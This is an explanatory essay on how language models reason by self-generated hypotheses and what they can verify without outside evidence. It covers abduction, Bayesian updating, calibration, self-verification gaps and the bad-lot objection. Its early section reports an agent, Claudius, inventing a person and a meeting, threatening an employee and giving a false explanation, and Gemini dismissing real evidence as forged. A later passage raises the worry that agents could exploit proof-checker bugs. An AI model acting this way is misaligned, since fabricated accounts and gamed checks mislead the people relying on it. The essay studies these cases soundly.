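# Self-generated hypotheses in language models, and how to verify them without outside evidence

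## What is reasoning by self-generated hypotheses?

A language model reasons by self-generated hypotheses when it proposes possible explanations for something and then settles on one. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives; chatbots such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. A hypothesis, or candidate, is any explanation or answer the model proposes, such as a diagnosis for some symptoms, a cause for a software fault, or an interpretation of an odd message. People reason this way every day, and they can usually check their hypotheses against outside evidence. A model with no search engine, no instrument and nobody to ask has to choose among its candidates using what it already has, so a plausible explanation is easily mistaken for a verified one.

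### Two cases from 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes an account of one conversation with the model by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI who had early access. Gemini would not accept that the year was 2025. When Karpathy sent it articles and images from that year, it replied that he was using generative AI to fool it. It listed "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were machine-made and cited tiny details in image thumbnails as further signs of forgery. Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and conceded that he had been right. He suspected that his version had a stale system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), which may have made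 the problem worse.

Gemini's explanations were all possible, since people do forge articles and try to trick chatbots. But their only support was that they would account for what Karpathy had sent. The model then found what it took to be signs of forgery in genuine material.

Search did not always end the confusion. In February 2026 a user's post, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, described Gemini 3 Pro with search switched on. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model gave a reasonable answer, but its displayed reasoning treated the news results as "alternate reality or satire". When asked for the most surprising events of 2026, it considered whether the system clock was wrong, whether the user wanted predictions, and whether it was in a special testing mode. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so someone who read only those would have seen nothing odd. Alice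 Blair, who writes a newsletter on AI, had the same experience in November. The reasoning summary classed her non-fiction as fiction set in the future, but the edits she received showed no sign of this.

The other case comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which describes how the company and Andon Labs, an AI evaluation firm, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called this agent (a model that acts through tools as well as chatting) Claudius. On 31 March 2025, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it wrote that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it announced that it would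 deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff.

On 1 April, Claudius used the date to explain its confusion. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic security said someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Nobody had played such a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the employees and went back to running the shop. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered. It does note that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was dealing with people over Slack, a workplace chat service.

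Gemini explained away real evidence, whereas Claudius made up evidence of its own. Once the invented meeting was in the notes, it looked like any other entry, and the agent could use it as if it were a record. The story was false, although it fitted the date and the agent returned to normal behaviour around the same time. These two anecdotes cannot show how often such things happen.

### Generating, ranking and testing

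Both episodes mix three steps. Generating means proposing candidate hypotheses, ranking means ordering them by how well they explain the existing evidence, and testing means making a new observation for which they predict different results.

The discovery of Neptune, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) uses as an example, has all three. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The theory might be false, or an unknown eighth planet might be disturbing the orbit. Newton's theory had succeeded for so long that John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier, working independently, both preferred the second explanation. They ranked the hypotheses well, but the planet was still a conjecture until astronomers observed it.

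Philosophers call reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it "abduction", a term from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). In his schema, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* presents it, if a hypothesis, A, would make a surprising fact unsurprising, that gives grounds only for suspecting A. The reasoner then deduces testable consequences from A and judges it, by induction, on how many of them hold. Most philosophers now use "abduction" for something stronger, inference to the best explanation, which Gilbert Harman set out in 1965. It means inferring that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any rival. In a passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Harman says the reasoner must first be able to reject all the alternatives. Bas van Fraassen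 later objected that people compare only the explanations they have thought of, so the winner may be merely "the best of a bad lot".

Peirce's version gives a reason to investigate a hypothesis, while Harman's gives a reason to believe it. If a model has done only enough work to justify investigating a hypothesis but presents it as a conclusion to believe, it has skipped a step, and the reader can't easily tell. Research on language models also sometimes leaves testing out of abduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines abduction as generation followed by selection and treats verification as a separate step in the larger systems that contain it.

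### What a model has to work with

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually allow some randomness in this choice, so a second run may produce different hypotheses.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery, then thick engine oil, and concludes that "based on your description" the battery is the most likely cause. The user had given no description beyond the cold. The same process generates both the candidates and the sentence that ranks them, and that sentence can appear whether or not the model has weighed the candidates.

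A model can weigh its hypotheses using only the prompt, which includes the instructions, the question and any accompanying material, and whatever training left in its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Everything it writes on the way to an answer derives from those two sources. This also holds for reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes them as generating and comparing several outcomes before selecting one. Floridi and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 produces these steps as hidden tokens, a kind of scratchpad, through the ordinary next-token mechanism. Extra steps may well expose a contradiction or a slip in arithmetic,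 but they cannot supply today's date if the prompt doesn't include it.

For that it needs outside evidence: information that is neither in the prompt nor in the model's training, such as a tool result, a measurement, a document or a person's reply. By this definition the articles that Karpathy sent mid-conversation were outside evidence too. Why did they achieve so little, when a search achieved so much? Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives a way to think about it:

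P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

The probability of a hypothesis after some evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a model starts at 99 to 1 in favour of "it is 2024 and the user is forging things" over "it is 2025". The model is then given an article dated 2025. Such an article is certain to be available if the year is 2025 (probability 1) and nearly as likely if the user is a forger (say 0.9), so the odds fall to about 89 to 1. Ten such articles, each counted as independent, lower the odds to about 35 to 1. Now suppose the model instead runs its own search and finds results dated 2025, which a forger would have only a one in a thousand chance of planting. That single search changes the original odds to about 10 to 1 in favour of 2025.

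Evidence changes the ranking of hypotheses only to the extent that they predict different observations. This also helps explain the later Gemini reports. If one hypothesis is "these search results are simulated," it predicts the same pages that the real web would return, so the search results do little to change the ranking.

### Calibration

A model's answer comes with a level of confidence, expressed in words such as "almost certainly" or as a percentage. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the claims turn out to be true. If a model makes ten claims with 80% confidence in each, about eight should be true. If only five are true, the model looks overconfident, and if all ten are, it may be underconfident. But ten claims are too few to be sure. If the claims are independent, a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and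 six or fewer right about 12% of the time.

Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated, even though they can't predict any of the tosses. Similarly, a model that cannot test its hypotheses can still report low confidence in them. Without search, Gemini had no sure way to establish the date, and further reasoning could not have justified more than a tentative answer. It could have replied that its training data seemed to end in 2024, that the present was probably later, and that the articles might well be real.

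### Do models perform abduction at all?

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models do not perform abduction. They say a model produces text from learned associations, without grasping truth or being able to check an explanation against the world. Its output looks like abduction because people wrote the training text and people often explain things, and the design of chatbots strengthens the impression. A person who sees smoke infers a real fire, whereas a model given the word "smoke" produces the word "fire" because the two often occur together as effect and cause. On this view, models contribute to discovery by producing candidate explanations, but play no part in justification. Floridi and colleagues also describe "over-abduction", a model's tendency to offer an explanation when a careful person would ask for more information.

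They anticipate the objection that models sometimes beat people on reasoning tests. They answer that a model may have learned the pattern of such tests in training, and may fail if the format changes.

One step in this argument is weak, because the fact that a model emits one token at a time does not settle what it computes in between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity representing Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed it and activated the pattern for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento", which is hard to explain if it had only memorised the sentence. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, they found candidate end-words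 such as "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the line. However, the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, the two-step route to Austin existed alongside a shortcut, and finding a state capital is very different from explaining a surprising fact. The evidence counts against "mere association" but does not show that Haiku performs abduction.

For most practical purposes, researchers don't need to settle the dispute, because they can measure the quality of the outputs either way. They can measure generation by checking whether the right explanation appears on the model's list. Google researchers gave more than 300 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to AMIE, a medical language model, and to board-certified clinicians. NEJM Journal Watch reports that AMIE listed the correct diagnosis more often than unassisted physicians,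 although it saw only the history of the illness and the clinicians also saw test results.

Selection can also be measured. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) gave models a rule and an observation, such as "all things that were in the bag are white" and "these balls are white". The model had to choose between a hypothesis (the balls were in the bag), its negation, and "neither is a good explanation". With no worked examples, GPT-4 chose correctly in 80% of the problems where the hypothesis was right and 93% of those where the negation was. It got none of the 108 "neither" problems right. Its total score was 42%, lower than the 50% it would have scored by answering "neither" every time.

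In each of those 108 problems, one of the two rejected options followed logically from the premises. For example, if nothing from the bag is white and these balls are white, then they did not come from the bag. That conclusion is true but doesn't explain why they are white. GPT-4 may have been answering a question about logic rather than explanation. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, got 63% of the "neither" problems right once it was given eight worked examples. Both models are old, so their scores are poor guides to current systems.

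Salimi and colleagues warn that higher accuracy does not necessarily mean genuine explanatory inference. This may not matter to someone who only wants the right diagnosis, but it matters more when the next problem differs from those in the test. The measurements do not refute Floridi and colleagues' point that if a model explains well because it has absorbed many similar explanations, its score on familiar puzzles will overstate how well it does on unfamiliar ones.

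## What can a model verify by thinking alone?

A model can verify an answer by thinking alone only when the answer follows from information in the prompt and the model's parameters. It is often hard to tell whether this is the case, because the model may have relevant information that it has not yet used.

### When the answer follows from what is given

A Sudoku is a simple example. In the 4-by-4 version, every row, column and two-by-two block must contain each of the numbers 1 to 4. Finding the solution may take several false starts, but anyone can check a finished grid against those twelve conditions and the printed clues, which fully determine whether it is correct.

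Proofs work the same way on a larger scale. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people normally leave the checking to a computer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

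The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued the next day, certified the proof as correct on four grounds. The formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, is the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code compiles. The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some written independently in different programming languages, accept the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reported that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64.

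Checkers can have bugs too, so Lean's developers recommend using several, in the hope that a bug in one will not appear in another (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). During 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such claims, advises readers to test AI-generated Lean code before trusting it. Nobody had yet done this systematically for the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with Lean code.

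As part of the certification, experts in Lean and number theory had to read Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis and judge whether it captures what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, because no checker can decide that.

A proof checker's verdict is a tool result, so it counts as outside evidence. But unlike a search result or a log, it adds no facts about the world, because the proof already determines the verdict. A model that made no mistakes could reach the same verdict by working through the steps in text. The tool makes the check fast and reliable.

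### When the deciding fact is missing

Suppose a server slows down every night, and a model proposes three causes: a backup job (probability 0.5), a memory leak, where a program keeps taking memory without releasing it (0.3), and heavy traffic (0.2). Assume that exactly one of these is right and that the probabilities are reasonable, perhaps because the model's training included many accounts of slow servers. The prompt also mentions the operating system, the age of the machine and the users' complaints, but each of these details is just as likely under any of the three causes.

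If c is that shared likelihood, then by Bayes' theorem the probability of the backup job given these facts is 0.5c / (0.5c + 0.3c + 0.2c), which is still 0.5. The other two probabilities don't change either. No matter how much the model writes about the three causes, the probabilities will stay the same if it reasons correctly. Its best guess is the backup job, and it will be right half the time.

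Philosophers call it underdetermination when several hypotheses fit everything observed. A check for consistency does not help, because all three causes pass it. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) builds this limit into its definition of a "hypothesis verifier", which reports only whether the observations have contradicted a hypothesis. In the paper's example, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. An agent bets on heads and learns that it has won. The verifier eliminates 0 but passes both 0.1 and 0.5, although at most one of them can be true. The paper also points out that an agent provably cannot learn to do better from feedback that has no connection to its goal.

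Now suppose someone finds a log showing that the backups were off during last night's slowdown. If the backup job were the cause, such a log would be very unlikely (say 0.02, to allow for a logging error). If the cause were a leak or traffic, the backups could easily have been off anyway (say 0.4 in each case). Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood gives 0.01, 0.12 and 0.08, which add up to 0.21. Dividing each product by 0.21 gives the new probabilities. The last column of the table shows what the new probabilities would have been if the log had shown the backups running.

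| Cause | Before the log | Likelihood of "backups off" | After "backups off" | After "backups on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup job | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Memory leak | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Traffic | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

The log nearly eliminates the favourite hypothesis. The odds of the leak against the traffic stay at three to two, because both predict the log equally well. To separate them, the model would need a different observation, such as a chart of memory use.

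### Conservation of expected evidence

Before anyone opens the log, the model can work out what it would believe after each possible result. Those future beliefs have to average out to its present belief. If H is a hypothesis and E is a possible piece of evidence, then H can be true in two ways, with E or without it:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) = P(E) × P(H | E), and similarly for "not E". Substituting gives the rule known as conservation of expected evidence:

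P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

For the backup job, the right-hand side is 0.21 × 0.048 + 0.79 × 0.620 = 0.5. So by the model's own estimates, reading the log will not, on average, make the backup job more probable. If one result would raise a hypothesis's probability, the other must lower it.

Opening the log is still worthwhile because it makes the model's guess more likely to be right, even though the average probability of each hypothesis stays the same. If the log shows the backups off, the model should switch its guess to the memory leak, and if it shows them on, the model should stay with the backup job. The guess will then be right 0.21 × 0.571 + 0.79 × 0.620 = 61% of the time, up from 50%.

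The same rule applies to arguments that a model writes for itself. Suppose it sets out to make the best case that the backup job is to blame. It could write much the same paragraph whether or not that is true. If the model was certain to produce that paragraph, then P(E) = 1 and the rule reduces to P(H | E) = P(H), so reading its own argument should leave it no more confident than before. If someone can predict that a model's reasoning will raise its confidence, the model is reasoning badly. A measure called the Martingale Score is based on this idea.

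### What computation can and cannot add

Information theory has a more general version of this limit, the data-processing inequality. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, explains that when someone uses Y to predict X, no processing of Y can make it a better source of information about X. Processing can remove noise or make a calculation feasible, but it cannot make up for missing data.

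To apply this to the server, let W be the true cause, D the prompt together with the model's parameters, and T the text that the model writes. The inequality is

I(W; T) ≤ I(W; D)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average. The reason is simple. The model computes T from D, possibly with some random choices that have nothing to do with the server. Once D is fixed, then, the chance of any particular text is the same whatever the cause: P(T | D, W) = P(T | D). Putting this into Bayes' theorem gives

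P(W | D, T) = P(W | D) × P(T | D, W) / P(T | D) = P(W | D)

Someone who had already drawn every possible conclusion from the prompt and the parameters would learn nothing about the server from the text. A human user may learn a lot from it because they don't have the parameters.

No real model has drawn every possible conclusion from the information it has. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that classical information theory is misleading here because it assumes observers with unlimited computing power. By its standards, mathematicians gain no information when they derive a theorem from axioms, and AlphaZero gained none when it learned to play board games at a superhuman level from only the rules and games against itself. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from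 data, and they show that computation can increase it. They focus on what makes good training data, but their objection applies equally to a model thinking about a prompt. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) notes that multiplying 3 by 5 to get 15 can be informative, and so can factoring 15 into 3 and 5, depending on what the user wanted to know.

In the server example, suppose the prompt had also mentioned, in passing, that each night is slower than the last until the weekly restart. A memory leak would produce this pattern, so let the pattern's likelihood be 0.6 under the leak and 0.1 under each of the other causes. The probabilities become 0.20 for the backup job, 0.72 for the leak and 0.08 for traffic. A model that missed this sentence on its first pass but used it on its second would give a much better answer without any outside evidence. If the prompt contains no such sentence,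 a second pass can't improve the answer in this way.

A second pass may also repeat the mistakes of the first. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) analyses a model that judges its own answers with the same blind spots it had when generating them. If the model rejects a fraction ε of its wrong answers, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/(1 − ε). For a model that approves 99% of its wrong answers, that limit is about 1.01, so approval raises a 50% probability of being right to at most about 50.3%.

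Repeating the check may not help. Suppose a model approves all its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If an answer has even odds of being right, one approval raises the odds to 1.25 to 1. Ten independent approvals would raise them to about 9 to 1. But if the model approves the same wrong answers every time, the odds after ten approvals are still 1.25 to 1.

Brilliant's more general bound depends on the strong assumption that, once the answer and the blind spot are fixed, the model's judgement carries no further information about whether the answer is right. This is reasonable for the server when the prompt contains nothing more to find. It is wrong for a Sudoku, where the model can find two 3s in the same row by checking again carefully. Brilliant accepts that the bound does not apply if the judge has access to something like a proof checker or a program it can run.

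### The generation–verification gap

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity that they could measure, the generation–verification gap. A model generates many answers to a question, and then the same model or another one judges them. In the simplest version it accepts or rejects each answer, and the gap is:

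gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers

In their worked example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Three of the model's five answers give the correct pay, $10, so its accuracy is 60%. The model then accepts two of the correct answers and a wrong one that includes an imaginary $2 bonus. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. The filter raises accuracy even though it rejects a correct answer and keeps a wrong one.

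Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of open models from 2023 and 2024, generating 128 answers to each question. The table gives their results for Alibaba's Qwen-2 family on trivia questions and 4-by-4 Sudokus, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
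| 1.5 | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

On trivia, no model gained even one point by filtering its own answers. This makes sense if a model that doesn't know who won a prize also can't recognise the winner's name among its guesses. On Sudoku, filtering raised the largest model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%, but the smaller models gained nothing, even though the rules and the grid were in principle all they needed to check an answer. Song and colleagues suspect that models see plenty of checked mathematics in training but few checked Sudokus, so the smaller ones could not carry out the check reliably. These models are old, and current ones would solve far more of the puzzles, but the results show that a model may be unable to verify an answer even when the problem contains everything needed to do so.

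Song and colleagues found that the gap also shrinks with repeated training. They had Qwen-1.5 models filter their own answers to school mathematics problems, trained them on the accepted answers, and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for large and small models. The answers also became less varied. When the researchers drew many answers per question from the 7-billion-parameter model, the chance that at least one was correct went down. This may be because the model could not recognise correct answers that it rarely produced, so the filter removed them.

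### Sharpening

Self-checking can improve a model even though it adds no information about the world, which seems to conflict with the data-processing inequality. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains this by proposing that a model can hold knowledge that is hard to get out. It is easy to compute how probable a given answer is under the model, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. A model that writes one token at a time may never produce the answer it would have rated highest.

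They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the answers it rates most highly itself:

sharpened answer ≈ the answer y that maximises r(y | x)

Here x is the prompt and r is a score computed from the model alone, such as the probability it assigns to the whole answer. The simplest method is to generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. Huang and colleagues found that, with N = 50, this often beat the usual method of picking the most probable token at each step, across seven models and six tasks. It works when correct answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones. In Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, correct answers to competition mathematics problems had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

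In the server example, a model that names each cause as often as its probability warrants says "backup job" 50% of the time, "memory leak" 30% of the time and "traffic" 20% of the time. It is right with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%. If it sharpens, it always says "backup job" and is right 50% of the time. Sharpening improves accuracy without new evidence, but it cannot raise accuracy above 50%, and a user who sees the same answer every time may mistake the model's consistency for certainty.

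Sharpening makes a model less accurate if it has the wrong favourite. Suppose the true probabilities are the same, but the model names the leak 60% of the time and each of the others 20%. It is right 32% of the time before sharpening and 30% after. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found a more serious version of this in training. They studied methods that reward a model for being confident, or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, without telling it which answers are correct. They showed mathematically that these methods all sharpen the model's existing preferences. With every method they tried, performance rose at first and later collapsed. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy at the start.

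Training on a small set of problems, however, avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. He and colleagues also report preliminary signs that a reward can keep working if it comes from a check that is easier than the original problem. This agrees with the Sudoku result, since confidence alone can only reinforce the answer a model already prefers, while a check that the model can carry out can lead it to reject that answer.

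### Checking facts from memory

The answers to many questions about the world, unlike those in the Sudoku and server examples, appear somewhere in a model's training data, and the difficulty is retrieving them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how the generation–verification gap arises for such facts. They distinguish it from the computational gap found in puzzles and from the aesthetic gap, where a model can prefer better writing than it can produce.

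Researchers invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained models on ten paraphrases of each. They used two sizes of model from each of four open families, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. At intervals, they asked each model to supply the answer ("What is the cure?") and to judge a proposed answer, which was sometimes false ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?"). In every family, the models learned to judge answers before they could supply them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models soon lost much of their ability to supply the answers, but their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

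Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using stock market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected incorrect ones 88% of the time. If Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right, the model will therefore accept only Alice's score in about 70% of cases and only Bob's in about 2%. In the rest it will accept both or neither. Setting the models to reason for longer did not close the gap, and it made the GPT models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

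Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia, which seems to contradict this result. But they had models judge their own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied candidates from elsewhere. When Alice proposes the right score, she has already done the hard part, and her proposal is outside evidence of a sort. A model working alone has to come up with the right candidate before its ability to recognise it is useful. Finding out how well models choose among their own candidates requires experiments that test this directly.

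Davidson and colleagues also found a weakness in using memory as a check. When they changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models began to give the new answer, but when asked to judge the old answer, they often accepted it as well as the new one. Nothing in the new training text stated that the old answer was now false. Real updates often omit this too. For example, an article about a new chief executive may never state that the previous one has left. A model that checks its answer against memory may therefore approve an answer that is no longer true.

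### Can a model learn to spot falsehoods from true statements alone?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a general result about this weakness. They represent each possible world as the set of statements true in it. A detector is given the possible worlds, but not which one is real. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order, and eventually receives every one. It can also check whether the language model under test would produce a given statement. After each step, it guesses whether that model ever produces a falsehood. The detector succeeds if, whichever world is real, its guesses eventually become correct and stay correct.

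Their first theorem is that such a detector exists if and only if some algorithm could identify the real world from the same stream of true statements. Few collections of worlds meet this condition, and in 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out exactly which ones do.

Karbasi and colleagues try to illustrate the difficulty with number worlds, where each world's "true statements" are the multiples of a single number (1, 2, 3 and so on). They wrongly state that no detector exists for this collection. A detector can eventually identify the world from the smallest number that has appeared. If that number is 6, the world is the multiples of 6. The theorem still holds, and a different collection does show the problem.

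Suppose all statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world 1 only statement 1 is true, in world 2 only the first two are, and so on. In one further world, every statement is true. The model under test produces every statement, so it is free of falsehoods only in that last world. An adversary shows the detector the statements in order. If every statement is true, the detector must at some point classify the model as free of falsehoods. Suppose it does so after statement 50. The evidence so far is equally consistent with world 50, in which the model produces endless falsehoods. So the adversary repeats the first 50 statements until the detector reverses its verdict, as it must to succeed in world 50. The adversary then shows statement 51 and continues in the same way. The detector's verdict keeps switching forever, so it fails in the world where every statement is true.

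The second theorem shows that labels remove the difficulty. If the detector sees all statements, each marked true or false, it can succeed for every countable collection of worlds, meaning any collection whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The detector assumes that the model produces no false statements until it sees one marked false that the model produces. In world 50, statement 51 will eventually arrive marked false, and the detector will then know that the model produces a false statement.

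The theorems assume that every statement is clearly true or false, the examples contain no errors, and the model under test takes no prompts. The detector has unlimited computing power and time, but it gets no signal when its guesses have become reliable. Karbasi and colleagues argue that detection should be even harder in practice, since it is impossible under such favourable conditions. This is only partly convincing, because their standard of success is much stricter than a practical one. Their detector has to work in every possible world, and one false statement among infinitely many counts against the model. The impossibility result does not rule out a tool that flags 95% of false answers to ordinary questions, which would still be useful.

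Real models learn from more than true statements. Their training text includes corrections, refuted theories and lists of common myths, and developers often add human ratings of good and bad answers. The theorem helps explain why such examples are valuable, but not how many a detector needs. These examples can teach a model only about the kinds of claim they cover. A model could learn from thousands of labelled diagnoses that slow servers rarely have a particular fault, but it would still need last night's log to know whether the backups were running.

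## Do models think of enough alternatives?

In the server example, we assumed that one of the three listed causes was right. Suppose instead that a failing disk is slowing the server down and the model didn't list that cause. Its conclusion will be false however well it ranks the backup job, the leak and the traffic.

### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen objects that inference to the best explanation can lead people to a false conclusion when they haven't considered the true explanation. Dellsén adapts one of his examples in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and finds that some cheese has disappeared. They don't think of a mouse, and consider only an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these three explanations, so under inference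 to the best explanation they should believe it.

*A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997) points out that the inference therefore needs another premise, which for van Fraassen is that the truth is more likely to be on the list than off it. In the server example, if there is a 40% chance that the real cause is not on the list, the backup job's probability falls from 50% to 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. A model that divides all its confidence among the listed causes leaves out the 0.6 factor.

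The philosopher Peter Lipton made two replies. The first was that people can always compare a hypothesis with its negation, and together those cover every possibility. Dellsén answers that a negation usually explains nothing. If someone comes home to a broken lock and overturned furniture, "a burglar broke in" explains the scene and "no burglar broke in" does not. Almost any hypothesis, including the living cheese, would therefore be a better explanation than its negation.

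Lipton's second reply starts from a point the objection grants, that scientists rank theories reliably. He argues that they could not do this unless their background beliefs were mostly true. Since those beliefs came from earlier rounds of generating and ranking, scientists must be good at generating true theories. Dellsén thinks this confuses two kinds of reliability. Scientists can reliably rank theories by the evidence, but they can rank them by closeness to the truth only through that evidence, which can mislead. In the early twentieth century, for example, the evidence favoured fixed continents over Alfred Wegener's drifting ones. Lipton's reply still has some force for language models on familiar problems, because their training text contains the explanations that people eventually found, but it has much less force on new problems.

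Jonah Schupbach objects that we shouldn't blame a form of inference for bad input, since even valid logic can give false conclusions from false premises. But Dellsén points out that the premises in the mouse example are true. The cheese did disappear, and the prank is the best of the three explanations. The inference still reaches an improbable conclusion, which valid logic never does from true premises.

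Other philosophers accept the objection and change the rule. Alan Musgrave requires the best candidate to also be good enough, though Dellsén complains that nobody has worked out what "good enough" means. Dellsén would rather weaken the conclusion and treat the best candidate only as a working hypothesis to guide further investigation. This is close to Peirce's version of abduction.

### When more thought helps

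*There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (Davey, 2024) distinguishes bad lots that more thought would fix from those it would not. In an "easy" case, someone who is angry with one roommate finds a mess in the kitchen and concludes that this roommate made it. A calmer person would soon have thought of the other roommate. Requiring a minimum number of candidates does not solve the problem, because an angry person might come up with seven theories before considering the other roommate.

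In a "hard" case, too little is known to rule out other explanations. Suppose someone searches a large, unfamiliar forest for Bigfoot by day and by night, in different seasons and with hidden cameras, and finds nothing. The best available explanation is that no Bigfoot lives there. But if experts know little about the forest, they can't rule out an animal that is unusually good at hiding. Davey's rule therefore requires a person to be justified in believing both that the hypothesis is the best of those easily available and that it would stay the best if the investigation continued. In *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, Shaffer (2021) defends a more permissive rule, which lets people accept the best known explanation provisionally while they look for a better one. Davey replies that this is a good way to run an investigation but does not justify belief.

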